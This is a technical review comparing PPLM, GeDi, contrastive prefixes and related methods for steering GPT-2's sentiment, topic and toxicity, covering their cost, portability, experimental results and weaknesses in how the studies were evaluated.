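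Training a prefix saves less computation than its small size suggests, because the gradient has to propagate back through the whole frozen model to reach it. In Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, the prefix had about 0.1 per cent as many trainable parameters as the full model, but one pass through 22,000 training examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning the full model.

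Contrastive training takes more computation than this because GPT-2 must score every text under every prefix of the aspect. For sentiment, Qian and colleagues trained two prefixes on 11,250 reviews, with 50 passes through the data, or about 1.1 million scorings. At Li and Liang's speed, that would take about ten hours. This estimate is rough because film reviews are longer than descriptions of tables and the two groups used different hardware. If it is close, a pair of sentiment prefixes takes about as long to train as a GeDi helper.

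### Stored parameters and memory

For GPT-2 medium, a PPLM classifier has 1,025 parameters per class, and a prefix of ten positions has 10 × 49,152 = 491,520 parameters. The next table gives their file sizes, assuming four bytes per parameter.

| Stored item | Parameters | Relative to GPT-2 medium | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM word list | 0 | 0 | negligible |
| PPLM sentiment classifier, five classes | 5,125 | 0.0015% | 20 KB |
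| Two sentiment prefixes | 983,040 | 0.3% | 4 MB |
| Fourteen topic prefixes | 6,881,280 | 2% | 28 MB |
| GeDi helper | 345 million | 100% | 1.4 GB |

One GeDi helper covers both sentiments, or any number of topics, while each attribute needs its own prefix. Even so, one helper takes up as much storage as about 700 prefixes.

The figures for prefixes don't include the matrix that produces the prefix during training. A matrix that expands 512 numbers to the 49,152 needed for one prefix position has about 25 million entries, 50 times as many as the finished prefix.

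Lorandi and Belz list 1.5 GB for PPLM and 9.4 GB for GeDi, but most of that difference comes from the choice of base model. They ran PPLM on GPT-2 medium (1.5 GB) and GeDi on GPT-2 XL (6.4 GB). The GeDi figure also includes two helper models of 1.5 GB each, one for sentiment and one for topics. With GPT-2 medium and a single helper, GeDi would need about 3 GB.

These totals include only the models' weights. PPLM needs extra working memory during generation because its backward passes use intermediate results that ordinary generation can discard.

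Prefix-based systems can be large. Prior CTG, a later system that derives its prefixes from a trained network, took up 6.6 GB when Lorandi and Belz ran it, and GPT-2 medium accounted for only 1.5 GB of that. They did not run contrastive prefixes.

### Time per generated text

Three studies timed both PPLM and GeDi. All times in the table are in seconds.

| Study | Unit | Unsteered | Prefixes | GeDi | PPLM | PPLM relative to GeDi |
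|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | one token | 0.060 | – | 0.095 | 3.116 | 33 times |
| Qian and colleagues | one completion | 0.507 | 0.643 | 0.960 | 11.212 | 12 times |
| Lorandi and Belz, sentiment | one text | – | – | 2.84 | 37.42 | 13 times |
| Lorandi and Belz, topic | one text | – | – | 3.15 | 11.71 | 4 times |

At the speeds Krause and colleagues measured, GPT-2 XL takes about 15 seconds to generate 256 tokens without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. The other studies found smaller gaps between PPLM and GeDi.

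Text length is one reason the measured slowdowns for PPLM differ. Krause and colleagues point out that ten updates per token require ten forward and ten backward passes, which adds about 20 times the work of ordinary generation. This is close to the result of Qian and colleagues, whose completions had at most 50 tokens in most tasks and took PPLM 22 times as long as unsteered GPT-2. In sentiment control, the work per token rises as the text grows because PPLM changes the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. When Krause and colleagues generated 256 tokens, PPLM took 52 times as long as the unsteered model. They also used a larger base model, so length may not explain the whole difference.

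PPLM's running time also depends on the number of updates per token. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, PPLM took 3.2 times as long for sentiment as for topics, which is close to the ratio in the original settings of ten updates per token for sentiment and three for topics. Their appendix lists three updates for sentiment and ten for topics, but the timings suggest that the labels are swapped.

Lorandi and Belz also used GeDi with the larger model and longer outputs. They ran it on GPT-2 XL with a limit of 100 tokens, and PPLM on the much smaller GPT-2 medium with a stated limit of 50. The ratios of 13 and 4 therefore understate how much slower PPLM is than GeDi on the same base model and at the same length. Krause et al. and Qian et al. each ran both methods on a single base model, so their ratios of 33 and 12 are better guides for sentiment control.

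PPLM's selection step would widen the gap, because keeping the best of ten texts takes ten times the computation. A computer can generate the ten texts side by side, so the waiting time need not rise tenfold. Lorandi and Belz generated a single sample per prompt, and the other two timings apparently leave the step out as well. PPLM's best sentiment results from 2019 depended on this step, so none of the times in the table covers the work needed to reproduce them.

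Prefixes were the fastest of the three methods, though Qian and colleagues still found that they took 27 per cent longer than unsteered GPT-2. Ten extra positions in the cache should add very little work, so part of the difference may come from the software or from longer completions, as they reported time per completion rather than per token.

### How the overhead changes with the base model

GeDi's extra time comes almost entirely from running the helper, so it stays about the same whatever the size of the base model. Its relative overhead is

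time for the helper / time for the base model

In the test on GPT-2 medium, the helper was as large as the base model and added 89 per cent to the running time. On GPT-2 XL it added 58 per cent. Nobody reported a timing for GPT-3, but the model sizes suggest a much smaller increase, since two passes through a 345-million-parameter helper involve about 0.4 per cent as many parameters as one pass through a 175-billion-parameter model.

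PPLM does not get this benefit because its extra passes go through the base model. If each pass through the base model takes ten times as long, PPLM's updates also take ten times as long. Krause and colleagues judged that PPLM would be prohibitively slow on GPT-3, even for someone with full access to the model.

The number of texts also affects which method takes less total time. In Qian and colleagues' timings, GeDi is about 10 seconds faster per completion than PPLM. If GeDi's helper takes a full day to train, GeDi makes up that time after about 8,400 completions. PPLM therefore takes less total time for trying out an attribute on a few hundred texts, but it is a poor choice for a service that writes thousands a day.

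### Access to the base model

| Method | Access needed for training | Access needed for generation |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, word list | none | gradients and a cache that the user can change |
| PPLM, classifier | output vectors | gradients, output vectors and a cache that the user can change |
| GeDi | none | next-token probabilities |
| Contrastive prefixes | gradients | a way to insert keys and values into the cache |

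PPLM is the most demanding method because it needs gradients from the base model for every token it generates. Prefixes need gradients only during training, so a company that hosts a model could train them itself and let customers choose among them without giving anyone access to the model's internal state.

GeDi needs only the base model's output, but its helper model must use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GeDi multiplies a list of numbers from each model entry by entry, so each entry must stand for the same token in both lists. If one model treats "superb" as a single token and the other splits it into "sup" and "erb", the lists do not match.

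Steering a model through a company's interface can be slow. To steer GPT-3, Krause and colleagues had to send a new request for every token, so a text of 256 tokens would take 256 requests. The helper does only a tiny share of the computation, but the requests could easily add more delay than the helper does. None of the three methods can work through an interface that returns only finished text.

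### Adding an attribute or replacing the base model

| Method | New attribute | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, word list | write a list | keep the list, retune the strength |
| PPLM, classifier | train a small classifier | retrain the classifier, retune the strength |
| GeDi | train a helper, or enter a new topic word | keep the helper if the tokenizer is the same |
| Contrastive prefixes | train new prefixes | retrain every prefix |

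PPLM is the easiest to extend because adding a word list or classifier doesn't change the existing ones. Combining attributes also adds little time. In tests by Lorandi and Belz, PPLM took 14.6 seconds per text to control sentiment and topic together, compared with 11.7 seconds for topic alone.

For GeDi, a new kind of attribute usually requires another helper, which takes up to a day to train and another 1.4 GB to store. Topics are the exception, because a new topic word needs no extra training or storage, though it gives weaker control over some topics.

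The training a new prefix needs depends on whether there are already prefixes for the same aspect, such as sentiment or topic. Someone who has sentiment prefixes and wants to control topics can train the topic prefixes separately and place both kinds in the cache. Adding a fifteenth topic to a set of fourteen is harder, because the discriminative loss compares each prefix with all the others in its aspect. Retraining all fifteen together would include every comparison. Training only the new prefix against the fourteen old ones would take less compute, but the old ones would not be trained to steer away from the new topic. Qian and colleagues trained each set together and did not test this shortcut.

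Li and Liang note that one copy of the base model can process texts with different trained prefixes in the same batch, so it could write a positive review for one user and sports news for another at the same time.

When the base model is replaced, GeDi goes from the least convenient method to the most convenient, because its helper doesn't use the base model's internal state. Krause and colleagues could therefore use helpers built from GPT-2 medium to steer both GPT-2 XL and GPT-3. Only the strength settings may need adjusting, unless the new model has a different tokenizer. In that case, the helper has to be trained again, starting from a small model with the matching vocabulary.

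A PPLM classifier takes the base model's vectors as input, so a new base model requires a new classifier. The classifier is quick to train, but finding the right steering strength takes longer. When Krause and colleagues moved PPLM to GPT-2 XL, they settled on a step size of 0.25 for sentiment, compared with the published value of 0.03 for GPT-2 medium, although changes in the public code may account for part of the difference.

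Prefixes are the least portable, since only the labelled training texts can be reused with another base model. A prefix has a key and a value for every layer, in the size the base model uses, so it does not fit a model with more layers or longer vectors. It would probably also fail on a different model of the same shape, because training fitted its keys and values to one set of weights.

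## The 2022 experiment that ran all three methods

Qian and colleagues compared contrastive prefixes with PPLM and GeDi in the paper that introduced the prefixes. They ran all three methods on GPT-2 medium with the same prompts and scored the outputs with the same classifiers, which removes many of the mismatches between figures from separate papers. But contrastive prefixes were their own method, and they took the settings for PPLM and GeDi from papers that had tested them under different conditions.

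### Prompts, judges and baselines

The sentiment test used 15 short openings from the PPLM experiments, such as "The lake" and "The potato". For each target sentiment, each method generated 45 completions of each opening, or 675 texts. The topic test used 20 openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", again with 45 completions each. Texts had at most 50 tokens, and GPT-2 large computed their perplexity.

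To judge sentiment, the researchers used RoBERTa, a pretrained network for classifying text, which they fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. The prefixes, GeDi's helper and PPLM's classifier had all been trained on film reviews, so no method shared training data with the sentiment judge. The topic judge was less independent of the prefixes. The researchers trained the two on separate halves of each topic dataset, so both learned the same definition of each topic.

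PPLM was left out of the topic test because its seven word lists did not match the topics in AGNews or DBPedia. It could have been tested with new word lists or a classifier trained on AGNews, so leaving it out was a design choice.

The two baselines were unsteered GPT-2 medium and the same model with a written instruction before the prompt. For sentiment, the instruction was "This is a positive review:" or "This is a negative review:". For topics, it was "The following is about" followed by the name of the topic.

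### The classifiers' verdict

Each cell gives the percentage of texts that the judge assigned to the target, with perplexity in brackets.

| Method | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | AGNews topics | DBPedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | 43.8 (13.6) | 56.2 (13.6) | 25.0 (14.1) | 7.2 (14.1) |
| Written instruction | 71.6 (15.5) | 74.4 (15.4) | 69.7 (15.4) | 46.6 (16.4) |
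| PPLM | 54.0 (14.4) | 82.7 (16.1) | not run | not run |
| GeDi | 96.7 (151.5) | 96.0 (105.6) | 96.4 (119.1) | not run |
| Contrastive prefixes | 79.9 (14.3) | 83.3 (14.0) | 91.6 (22.7) | 90.3 (35.4) |

GeDi had the strongest control in every test that included it, but its perplexity was 8 to 11 times that of unsteered GPT-2. The published samples suggest that its text was indeed less fluent. One negative text began with the plausible complaint "The book ends too abruptly", then broke into fragments and ended in a long row of exclamation marks.

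Contrastive prefixes matched PPLM on positive sentiment and beat it by 26 points on negative sentiment, with slightly lower perplexity both times. PPLM raised GPT-2's share of negative text by only 10 points.

The written instruction averaged 73 per cent over the two sentiments, even though it needs no training, compared with 68 per cent for PPLM and 70 per cent for prefixes trained without the contrast. In Li and Liang's trials, GPT-2 had failed to follow instructions for whole tasks. A phrase such as "This is a positive review:" is easier to follow, because the model only has to continue a text that carries that label. The phrase may also have helped because the judge had learned sentiment from reviews. In one sample, GPT-2 took the phrase too literally and described its own text as "the negative review".

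On topics, the instruction scored lower than the prefixes, by 22 points on AGNews and 44 on DBPedia. The instruction gives only the name of a topic, whereas the prefixes were trained on thousands of examples that show which texts the name covers in the dataset. When the instruction specified "world", for example, GPT-2 continued "The central theme" with a passage about a novel.

Qian and colleagues also tried an instruction that specified both sentiment and topic. For negative text, the instruction produced the target sentiment 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for two concatenated prefixes, but it produced the target topic 44 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the prefixes.

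### The human verdict

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged some of the same texts. Each task showed a prompt with completions by the different methods and asked which had the best language and which best matched the target attribute. The instructions were to ignore the attribute when judging the language, and to ignore the language when judging the attribute. There were 100 tasks for sentiment and 100 for AGNews topics. Three workers did each task, and the table gives the percentage of tasks in which the majority chose each method.

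| Method | Sentiment, best match | Sentiment, best language | Topic, best match | Topic, best language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 29 | 38 | 17 | 29 |
| PPLM | 16 | 24 | – | – |
| GeDi | 21 | 16 | 49 | 17 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 34 | 22 | 34 | 54 |

These figures are shares of a vote, so they are not comparable with the classifiers' percentages. Random voting would give each method 25 per cent on sentiment and 33 per cent on topics.

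The prefixes led on matching the sentiment, with 34 tasks to the instruction's 29. If workers had no preference between the two, a gap at least that large would appear in about 60 per cent of such experiments. The human results are therefore not good evidence that trained prefixes control sentiment better than a one-line instruction. On language, the prefixes ranked behind both the instruction and PPLM, though PPLM led them by only two tasks.

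When steering by topic, the prefixes clearly produced the best language. Their lead over the instruction, 54 to 29, would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. GeDi's lead on matching the topic, 49 to 34, is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topics. Three workers can pick three different methods, which leaves no majority. The published shares add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers must have settled such ties or left them out, but they do not say which.

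GeDi scored 96 per cent on sentiment with the classifier but won only 21 per cent of the workers' votes. Qian and colleagues explain that when several completions matched the target equally well, workers tended to choose the one with the best language, despite their instructions. Such ties must have been common, because if 96 per cent of GeDi's texts and 80 per cent of the prefixes' texts match the target independently, both match in about 77 per cent of tasks. GeDi's low vote is therefore compatible with very strong control.

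GeDi's language was the worst by both perplexity and human judgement, but perplexity was a poor guide to the other methods. In the topic tests, the texts written with the instruction had a perplexity of 15, against 23 for the prefixes, yet workers preferred the language of the prefixes almost twice as often. The researchers inspected the texts and found that the instruction had made GPT-2 repeat itself, which lowers perplexity.

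### Settings from other experiments

Qian and colleagues ran GeDi on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model than the GPT-2 XL used in its original tests. For the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues chose GeDi's settings while steering GPT-2 XL, partly by looking over the generated text. Qian and colleagues took their settings from a later version of the paper, whose main experiments also used GPT-2 XL. For sentiment, they set the exponent ω to 20 and the filter ρ to 0.7.

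The prompts were also much shorter in the 2022 experiment, averaging 11.8 characters for sentiment and 14.5 for topic. GeDi's original prompts had at least 150 characters for sentiment and at least 30 for topic. Qian and colleagues suggest that the short prompts may be one reason for GeDi's poor language. This is plausible because GeDi's weighting is strongest on the first few tokens, when a two-word prompt gives GPT-2 little context. When the prompts were long book openings, annotators had rated GeDi's text either almost as fluent as PPLM's or more fluent.

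The 2022 paper also does not describe how it sampled text, which can greatly affect perplexity. In the preprint, Krause and colleagues used only greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, but greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt, so producing 45 different completions requires random sampling. Gu and colleagues measured unsteered GPT-2 medium on two prompts and found a perplexity of 22 when it sampled from the top 10 tokens, 46 with the top 100 and 58 with the top 200. If GeDi sampled from a longer list than the other methods, part of its high perplexity came from sampling rather than steering.

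It is unclear whether the PPLM runs used the selection step. Dathathri and colleagues list seven settings for sentiment, including the number of candidate texts per output (10) and the diversity threshold for discarding repetitive ones (0.9). Qian and colleagues list only the other five. Their timings suggest that the step was off but don't prove it, because a GPU can generate several candidates at once.

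The control scores also don't show whether the 2022 experiment used selection. In the 2019 ablation, gradients alone raised the external classifier's score by 12 points, and gradients with selection raised it by 27. The 2022 gain was 18 points, but it was averaged over both sentiments and measured with a different classifier. If selection was off, the 2022 experiment probably understated what the full PPLM procedure can do.

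PPLM's step size may also have been unsuitable. Qian and colleagues used the original code with the published value of 0.03, but the main public version of that code needs different settings, and they don't say which version they used. A badly chosen step size would be consistent with the result for negative sentiment, where PPLM's control and perplexity both stayed close to those of unsteered GPT-2.

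The small number of prompts limits the precision of all the sentiment scores. Completions of the same prompt resemble each other, so 675 texts carry less information than 675 independent ones would. If a method's success rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 15 prompts would have a standard error of about 4 points, however many completions were generated for each. Using the same prompts for every method makes the differences between methods somewhat more precise, but the 0.6-point gap between PPLM and the prefixes on positive sentiment is still too small to show which is better.

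### Why one operating point cannot rank two methods

Varying the strength setting of a method such as PPLM or GeDi traces a curve of control against perplexity. The 2022 experiment measured only one point on each method's curve. PPLM's text was almost as fluent as unsteered GPT-2's, while GeDi had nearly complete control but poor language. Because the two points differ in both control and perplexity, they do not show which method would produce better language at the same level of control.

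Gu and colleagues measured such curves in the same year. They increased the strength of each method from zero to the highest value it could take before the text broke down, and computed control and perplexity at each setting. They then fitted a straight line to a smooth part of each curve. The slope of that line is the rise in perplexity per unit of control gained.

Their results include two curves that cross. They steered GPT-2 medium toward legal topics with PPLM and with FUDGE, starting from openings such as "The chicken", and counted the words from the legal list in each text. PPLM had a slope of 3.3 and FUDGE had a slope of 11.8. The values in the table are approximate because they come from lines reconstructed from these slopes and the published averages.

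| Legal words per text | Perplexity with FUDGE | Perplexity with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 55 |
| 2 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 69 | 61 |

FUDGE is more fluent than PPLM at one legal word per text, but PPLM is more fluent at three, so the result of a study that tested both methods at only one of these levels would depend on the level chosen. Comparing FUDGE at one word with PPLM at three would show that PPLM had stronger control and FUDGE better fluency, but it would not show that PPLM is more fluent when both are at three words.

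Comparing one result from each method is more informative when one method is better on both measures. Contrastive prefixes beat PPLM on both, most clearly on negative sentiment, where they achieved 80 per cent control against PPLM's 54 at almost the same perplexity. Raising PPLM's step size would probably have increased its perplexity, so PPLM could not easily have caught up that way. Selection might have closed more of the gap, because in 2019 it raised the classifier's score from 64 to 79 per cent while perplexity rose only from 42 to 47.

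The experiment does not show whether the prefixes or GeDi work better. It would have been fairer to lower GeDi's strength until it reached about 80 per cent control, and then compare perplexity.

### What CAT-PAW found about the trade-off

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to steering at the wrong positions. In one example, they used PPLM to steer text beginning "The potato" strongly towards the military. After the words "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely continuations were about crops and vegetables, but PPLM made "war" the most likely. The resulting text described the potato as a war weapon and soon repeated the word "war".

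Their remedy, CAT-PAW, changes the strength at every token. In weighted decoding, it replaces the fixed power λ on the attribute score with λ × f, where

f = (total probability the base model gives to attribute words) / (a fixed threshold)

When GPT-2 is unlikely to use a military word next, f is close to zero and the steering has little effect, but if such words are already likely, f can exceed 1 and strengthen the steering. With the same prompt and strength, the text GPT-2 produced under CAT-PAW called the potato one of the first major crops, then mentioned the British navy and the Napoleonic wars. A second version replaces the word list with a small trained network, but the word list usually worked better.

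CAT-PAW reduced the loss of fluency that came with control for all four methods tested (PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts). The researchers also repeated the positive-sentiment test with the 15 openings used in the 2022 comparison, sampling from the top 10 tokens throughout. They measured control as the average probability of positive sentiment assigned by a classifier trained on film reviews. The table shows control for PPLM and GeDi, with perplexity in brackets. The "best point" is the setting furthest below the fitted line among those with sufficient control.

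| Method | Extra perplexity per 10 points of control | Average over all strengths | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | – | 51.1 (41.7) | – |
| PPLM | 12.7 | 65.5 (56.4) | 76.2 (62.2) |
| PPLM with CAT-PAW | 5.7 | 66.6 (48.5) | 75.7 (52.4) |
| GeDi | 9.4 | 60.9 (51.0) | 65.7 (58.5) |
| GeDi with CAT-PAW | 5.3 | 61.4 (46.9) | 68.9 (51.6) |

In this experiment, PPLM controlled sentiment more strongly than GeDi at a similar perplexity, whereas Qian and colleagues found the reverse on the same prompts. Measured by slope, GeDi's perplexity rose less for each point of control. At the best points, however, PPLM gained 25 points of control while its perplexity rose by 21, and GeDi gained 15 while its perplexity rose by 17. The ranking therefore depends on how a study summarises the curves, even when whole curves are available.

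The two experiments probably tested different parts of each method's range. For PPLM, Gu and colleagues used up to three updates per token with a step size of 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The published setting of ten updates at 0.03 totals only 0.3, though the two figures may not be comparable if the code differed. For GeDi, they raised the exponent as high as 120 but did not mention the filter when listing their settings. The filter alone gave GeDi nearly complete control of sentiment in the original GeDi tests, so if they left it out, that would explain why GeDi's control was so much weaker here.

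Liu and colleagues had also found the opposite order on fluency when they tested DExperts, with PPLM's perplexity more than double GeDi's. The 2022 finding that GeDi produces much worse text than PPLM therefore depends on that experiment's settings and doesn't hold generally.

### A partial repeat by a competing team

In 2023, Ma and colleagues ran GeDi and both kinds of prefix again as baselines for Focused Prefix Tuning, but left out PPLM. They used the same 15 sentiment openings and 20 topic openings as prompts, though they cite a different paper for them. They generated 20 completions per prompt and target instead of 45, and used different classifiers to evaluate them.

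| Method | Sentiment control (%) | Perplexity | AGNews topic control (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | 52.9 | 68.5 | 33.8 | 65.1 |
| Plain prefixes | 71.9 | 21.8 | 84.8 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 78.7 | 23.1 | 85.8 | 38.2 |
| DExperts | 82.0 | 41.6 | not run | not run |
| GeDi | 97.3 | 127.1 | 95.5 | 93.9 |

The control scores are close to those of 2022. GeDi again scored highest, at 95 to 97 per cent, and contrastive prefixes were within three points of their earlier average on sentiment and within six on topics. Because a different team got these results with different classifiers, the control scores are unlikely to have come from a quirk of one classifier or from errors in one group's code.

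GeDi's perplexity on sentiment was also similar in the two experiments, at 127 in 2023 and an average of 129 in 2022. But unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 69 in 2023 and 14 in 2022, so GeDi's was less than twice the unsteered model's in 2023 and about nine times as high in 2022. The prefixes hardly changed perplexity in the 2022 sentiment test, but in 2023 their perplexity was a third of the unsteered model's.

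The most likely explanation is a difference in sampling. Ma and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.8 for their own method, but they do not say how they sampled from unsteered GPT-2 or which model computed perplexity. They also did not compare GeDi with the other methods on their measure of bias, because GeDi's decoding affects fluency. The repeat supports the finding that GeDi has higher perplexity than prefixes, but not the size of the damage to GPT-2's ordinary writing.

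Ma and colleagues had a reason to favour their own method, Focused Prefix Tuning, but none to favour contrastive prefixes over GeDi, so their rerun is a more neutral comparison of those two than the original experiment. But they had little reason to tune either baseline. They chose the strength of Focused Prefix Tuning to balance control and fluency, and report no such search for GeDi. They also repeated two weaknesses of the original experiment by using short prompts and testing each method at a single operating point.

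## Reducing toxic text: one task tried with all three methods

Language models learn from web pages, some of which contain insults, threats and slurs, and they sometimes produce similar abuse. Detoxification means steering a model away from it. PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes were all tested on this task. All three used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, from a public dataset released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The base models were GPT-2 and, in one test, GPT-3, so the results are for models from 2019 and 2020.

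### PPLM on adversarial triggers and ordinary prompts

For PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer toxicity classifier and used its gradient in reverse to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. They tested 13 prompts. Three were single words for ethnic or religious groups, and ten were adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that a search program had picked because they made GPT-2 write racist text. GPT-2 wrote 50 passages per prompt without steering and 50 with PPLM, and four volunteers labelled the passages as toxic or not.

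| Prompt | Toxic passages, unsteered | Toxic passages, PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 | 23 of 500 |

On the triggers, toxicity fell from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent, with a large drop for all ten. The rate for one of the three ordinary prompts rose from 8 to 10 per cent, a difference of one passage, and none of the three changes is statistically significant. The total for the three prompts fell from 15 toxic passages to 10, out of 150 in each condition, which could also be chance. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take about 1,100 passages per condition, so the test does not show whether PPLM helps with ordinary prompts.

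The triggers may also have been easy to disrupt. The search program fitted them to unmodified GPT-2, and PPLM alters the cached keys and values through which a trigger acts. Almost any change to the cache might weaken a trigger, even one not aimed at reducing toxicity. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control.

### GeDi on web prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues built the standard test set, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), from about 100,000 sentences of web text, each split into a prompt and a continuation. They scored the text for toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service, and called a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5.

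Krause and colleagues drew 5,000 of these prompts at random, 1,054 of them toxic, and had GPT-2 XL continue them. They counted one continuation per prompt with greedy decoding, and the most toxic of ten with top-p sampling. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which that continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Decoding | System | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
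| Top-p, worst of ten | Unsteered | 98 | 25 |
| | PPLM | 94 | 15 |
| | GeDi | 89 | 4 |
| Greedy | Unsteered | 79 | 5 |
| | PPLM | 71 | 2 |
| | GeDi | 67 | 1 |
| | GeDi's helper writing alone | 83 | 10 |

GeDi had the lowest toxicity rates throughout, and its advantage was clearest when GPT-2 XL sampled from harmless prompts. Neither method helped much when the prompt was already toxic.

GeDi had a similar effect on GPT-3, reducing the rate from 79 to 69 per cent on toxic prompts and from 5 to 1 per cent on the others. The figures for unsteered GPT-3 are identical to those for unsteered GPT-2 XL, including the standard deviations of the average scores, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

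Krause and colleagues also asked people to judge toxicity, using 100 prompts that looked harmless but tended to lead to toxic text. To find them, the researchers took prompts with Perspective scores between 0.3 and 0.5 that a second classifier considered non-toxic. They had GPT-2 XL continue each prompt 32 times and kept the 100 whose continuations the second classifier scored as most toxic on average. Three annotators then judged one text per prompt from each system. The table shows the percentage of texts that a majority of annotators called toxic, with fluency on a five-point scale in brackets.

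| Base model and decoding | Unsteered | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, top-p | 49 (4.10) | 30 (4.19) | 16 (4.07) |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 60 (4.32) | 28 (4.41) | 27 (4.47) |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57 (4.32) | not run | 21 (4.23) |

With greedy decoding, PPLM and GeDi reduced toxicity equally well. With top-p sampling, GeDi did better by 14 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. This may be because GeDi's filter removes the most suspect tokens, while PPLM only makes them less likely, so random sampling still picks one occasionally. Neither method noticeably reduced fluency.

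### All three methods on difficult prompts

Qian and colleagues ran all three methods on GPT-2 medium. They took the "challenging" prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* and dropped those with a Perspective score above 0.5, leaving 203. They generated 20 completions per prompt with each method, each at most 20 tokens long, and scored them with Perspective. They report toxicity as a percentage without defining it, so the figure could be the share of texts above a threshold or the average score.

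| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | 57.4 | 37.2 |
| Written instruction | 62.3 | 39.0 |
| PPLM | 30.0 | 148.5 |
| GeDi | 20.5 | 166.0 |
| Plain prefixes (no discriminative loss) | 51.7 | 78.7 |
| Contrastive prefixes, all data | 21.7 | 85.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 1,000 examples per label | 31.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 24 examples per label | 18.8 | 95.3 |
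| Contrastive prefixes, unlabelled text | 17.6 | 100.2 |
| Unlabelled text, no margin loss | 60.1 | 76.7 |

Contrastive prefixes produced less toxic text than PPLM, with lower perplexity. They came within about a point of GeDi's toxicity score, with half its perplexity. The written instruction, "This is a non-toxic comment:", made the results slightly worse, perhaps because it led GPT-2 to imitate online comment sections, where abuse is common.

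Every trained method raised the perplexity, and all but one at least doubled it. In the sentiment test, PPLM and the prefixes trained on all the data had changed it little. A successful method should raise perplexity somewhat here, because GPT-2's most likely continuation of these prompts is often abusive and the method has to choose less likely words. But plain prefixes also doubled the perplexity while barely reducing toxicity, so part of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the style of the training comments.

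Among the four complete versions of contrastive prefixes, lower toxicity always came with higher perplexity. The version trained on 24 examples per label produced less toxic text than the one trained on all the data, but the text was also stranger, and garbled text may score as harmless because it has no clear meaning. GeDi's published sample from this test has a blank in the middle of a sentence and then breaks into fragments. Qian and colleagues used human judges only for sentiment and topic, so nobody rated these texts by hand. In the GeDi experiments, people rated GeDi's text about as fluent as that of unsteered GPT-2 XL, but those experiments used a larger base model and different prompts.

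### Why avoiding something needs a contrast

The discriminative loss mattered far more here than for topics. Plain prefixes, which are trained without it, reduced toxicity by 6 points, only a sixth of the 36-point reduction from contrastive prefixes. On topics, plain prefixes achieved nine-tenths of the contrastive prefixes' effect for AGNews and six-tenths for DBPedia. Qian and colleagues explain that detoxification requires the model to avoid certain words in certain contexts, which a prefix cannot learn from examples of acceptable text alone.

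A short calculation shows why such examples teach so little. Imagine an ideal prefix that makes GPT-2 write only texts with attribute a and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Each of those texts becomes 1/p(a) times as likely, where p(a) is the share of GPT-2's ordinary output that has the attribute. The language-modelling loss on each text therefore falls by

ln(1 / p(a))

If 5 per cent of GPT-2's output is about sport, a perfect sports prefix lowers the loss by ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, per text. If 95 per cent of its output is non-toxic, a perfect non-toxic prefix lowers the loss by only about 0.05 nats per text. Imitating the style of the training comments can lower the loss by more than that, so a plain prefix mostly learns style.

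The discriminative loss does not depend on how rare toxic text is. With two equally common labels, it starts at ln 2, or 0.69 per text, when the prefixes do not distinguish the labels, and approaches zero as they learn to. Qian and colleagues weighted this loss by 0.2 and the language-modelling loss by 0.8. Even with those weights, perfect separation of the labels reduces the total loss by 0.14, compared with 0.04 for perfect avoidance of toxic text under the language-modelling loss.

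GeDi's results also suggest that contrasting clean with toxic text helps. When the helper wrote alone under the label "clean", Perspective flagged its text more often than unsteered GPT-2 XL's. The rates fell well below the unsteered ones when GeDi used the same helper to compare "clean" with "dirty". This comparison is inexact because a different model writes the text in each case. However, human judges found the helper's own text less toxic than unsteered text on the trigger prompts (37 against 60 per cent). PPLM also uses a contrast, since its classifier learns from both toxic and harmless comments.

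### A judge trained on similar comments

Jigsaw trained Perspective on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The three steering methods also used Jigsaw's comment data for training, so Perspective and the steering models probably make some of the same mistakes. If both treat a harmless mention of gay people as abuse, a steered model can improve its toxicity score by avoiding the subject.

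In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found this circularity throughout the field. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, filter what models learned from and grade the results, so they could not see errors shared by all the stages. The human ratings of PPLM and GeDi avoid this problem, although Krause and colleagues used classifiers to select their trigger prompts. The comparison by Qian and colleagues relies entirely on Perspective.

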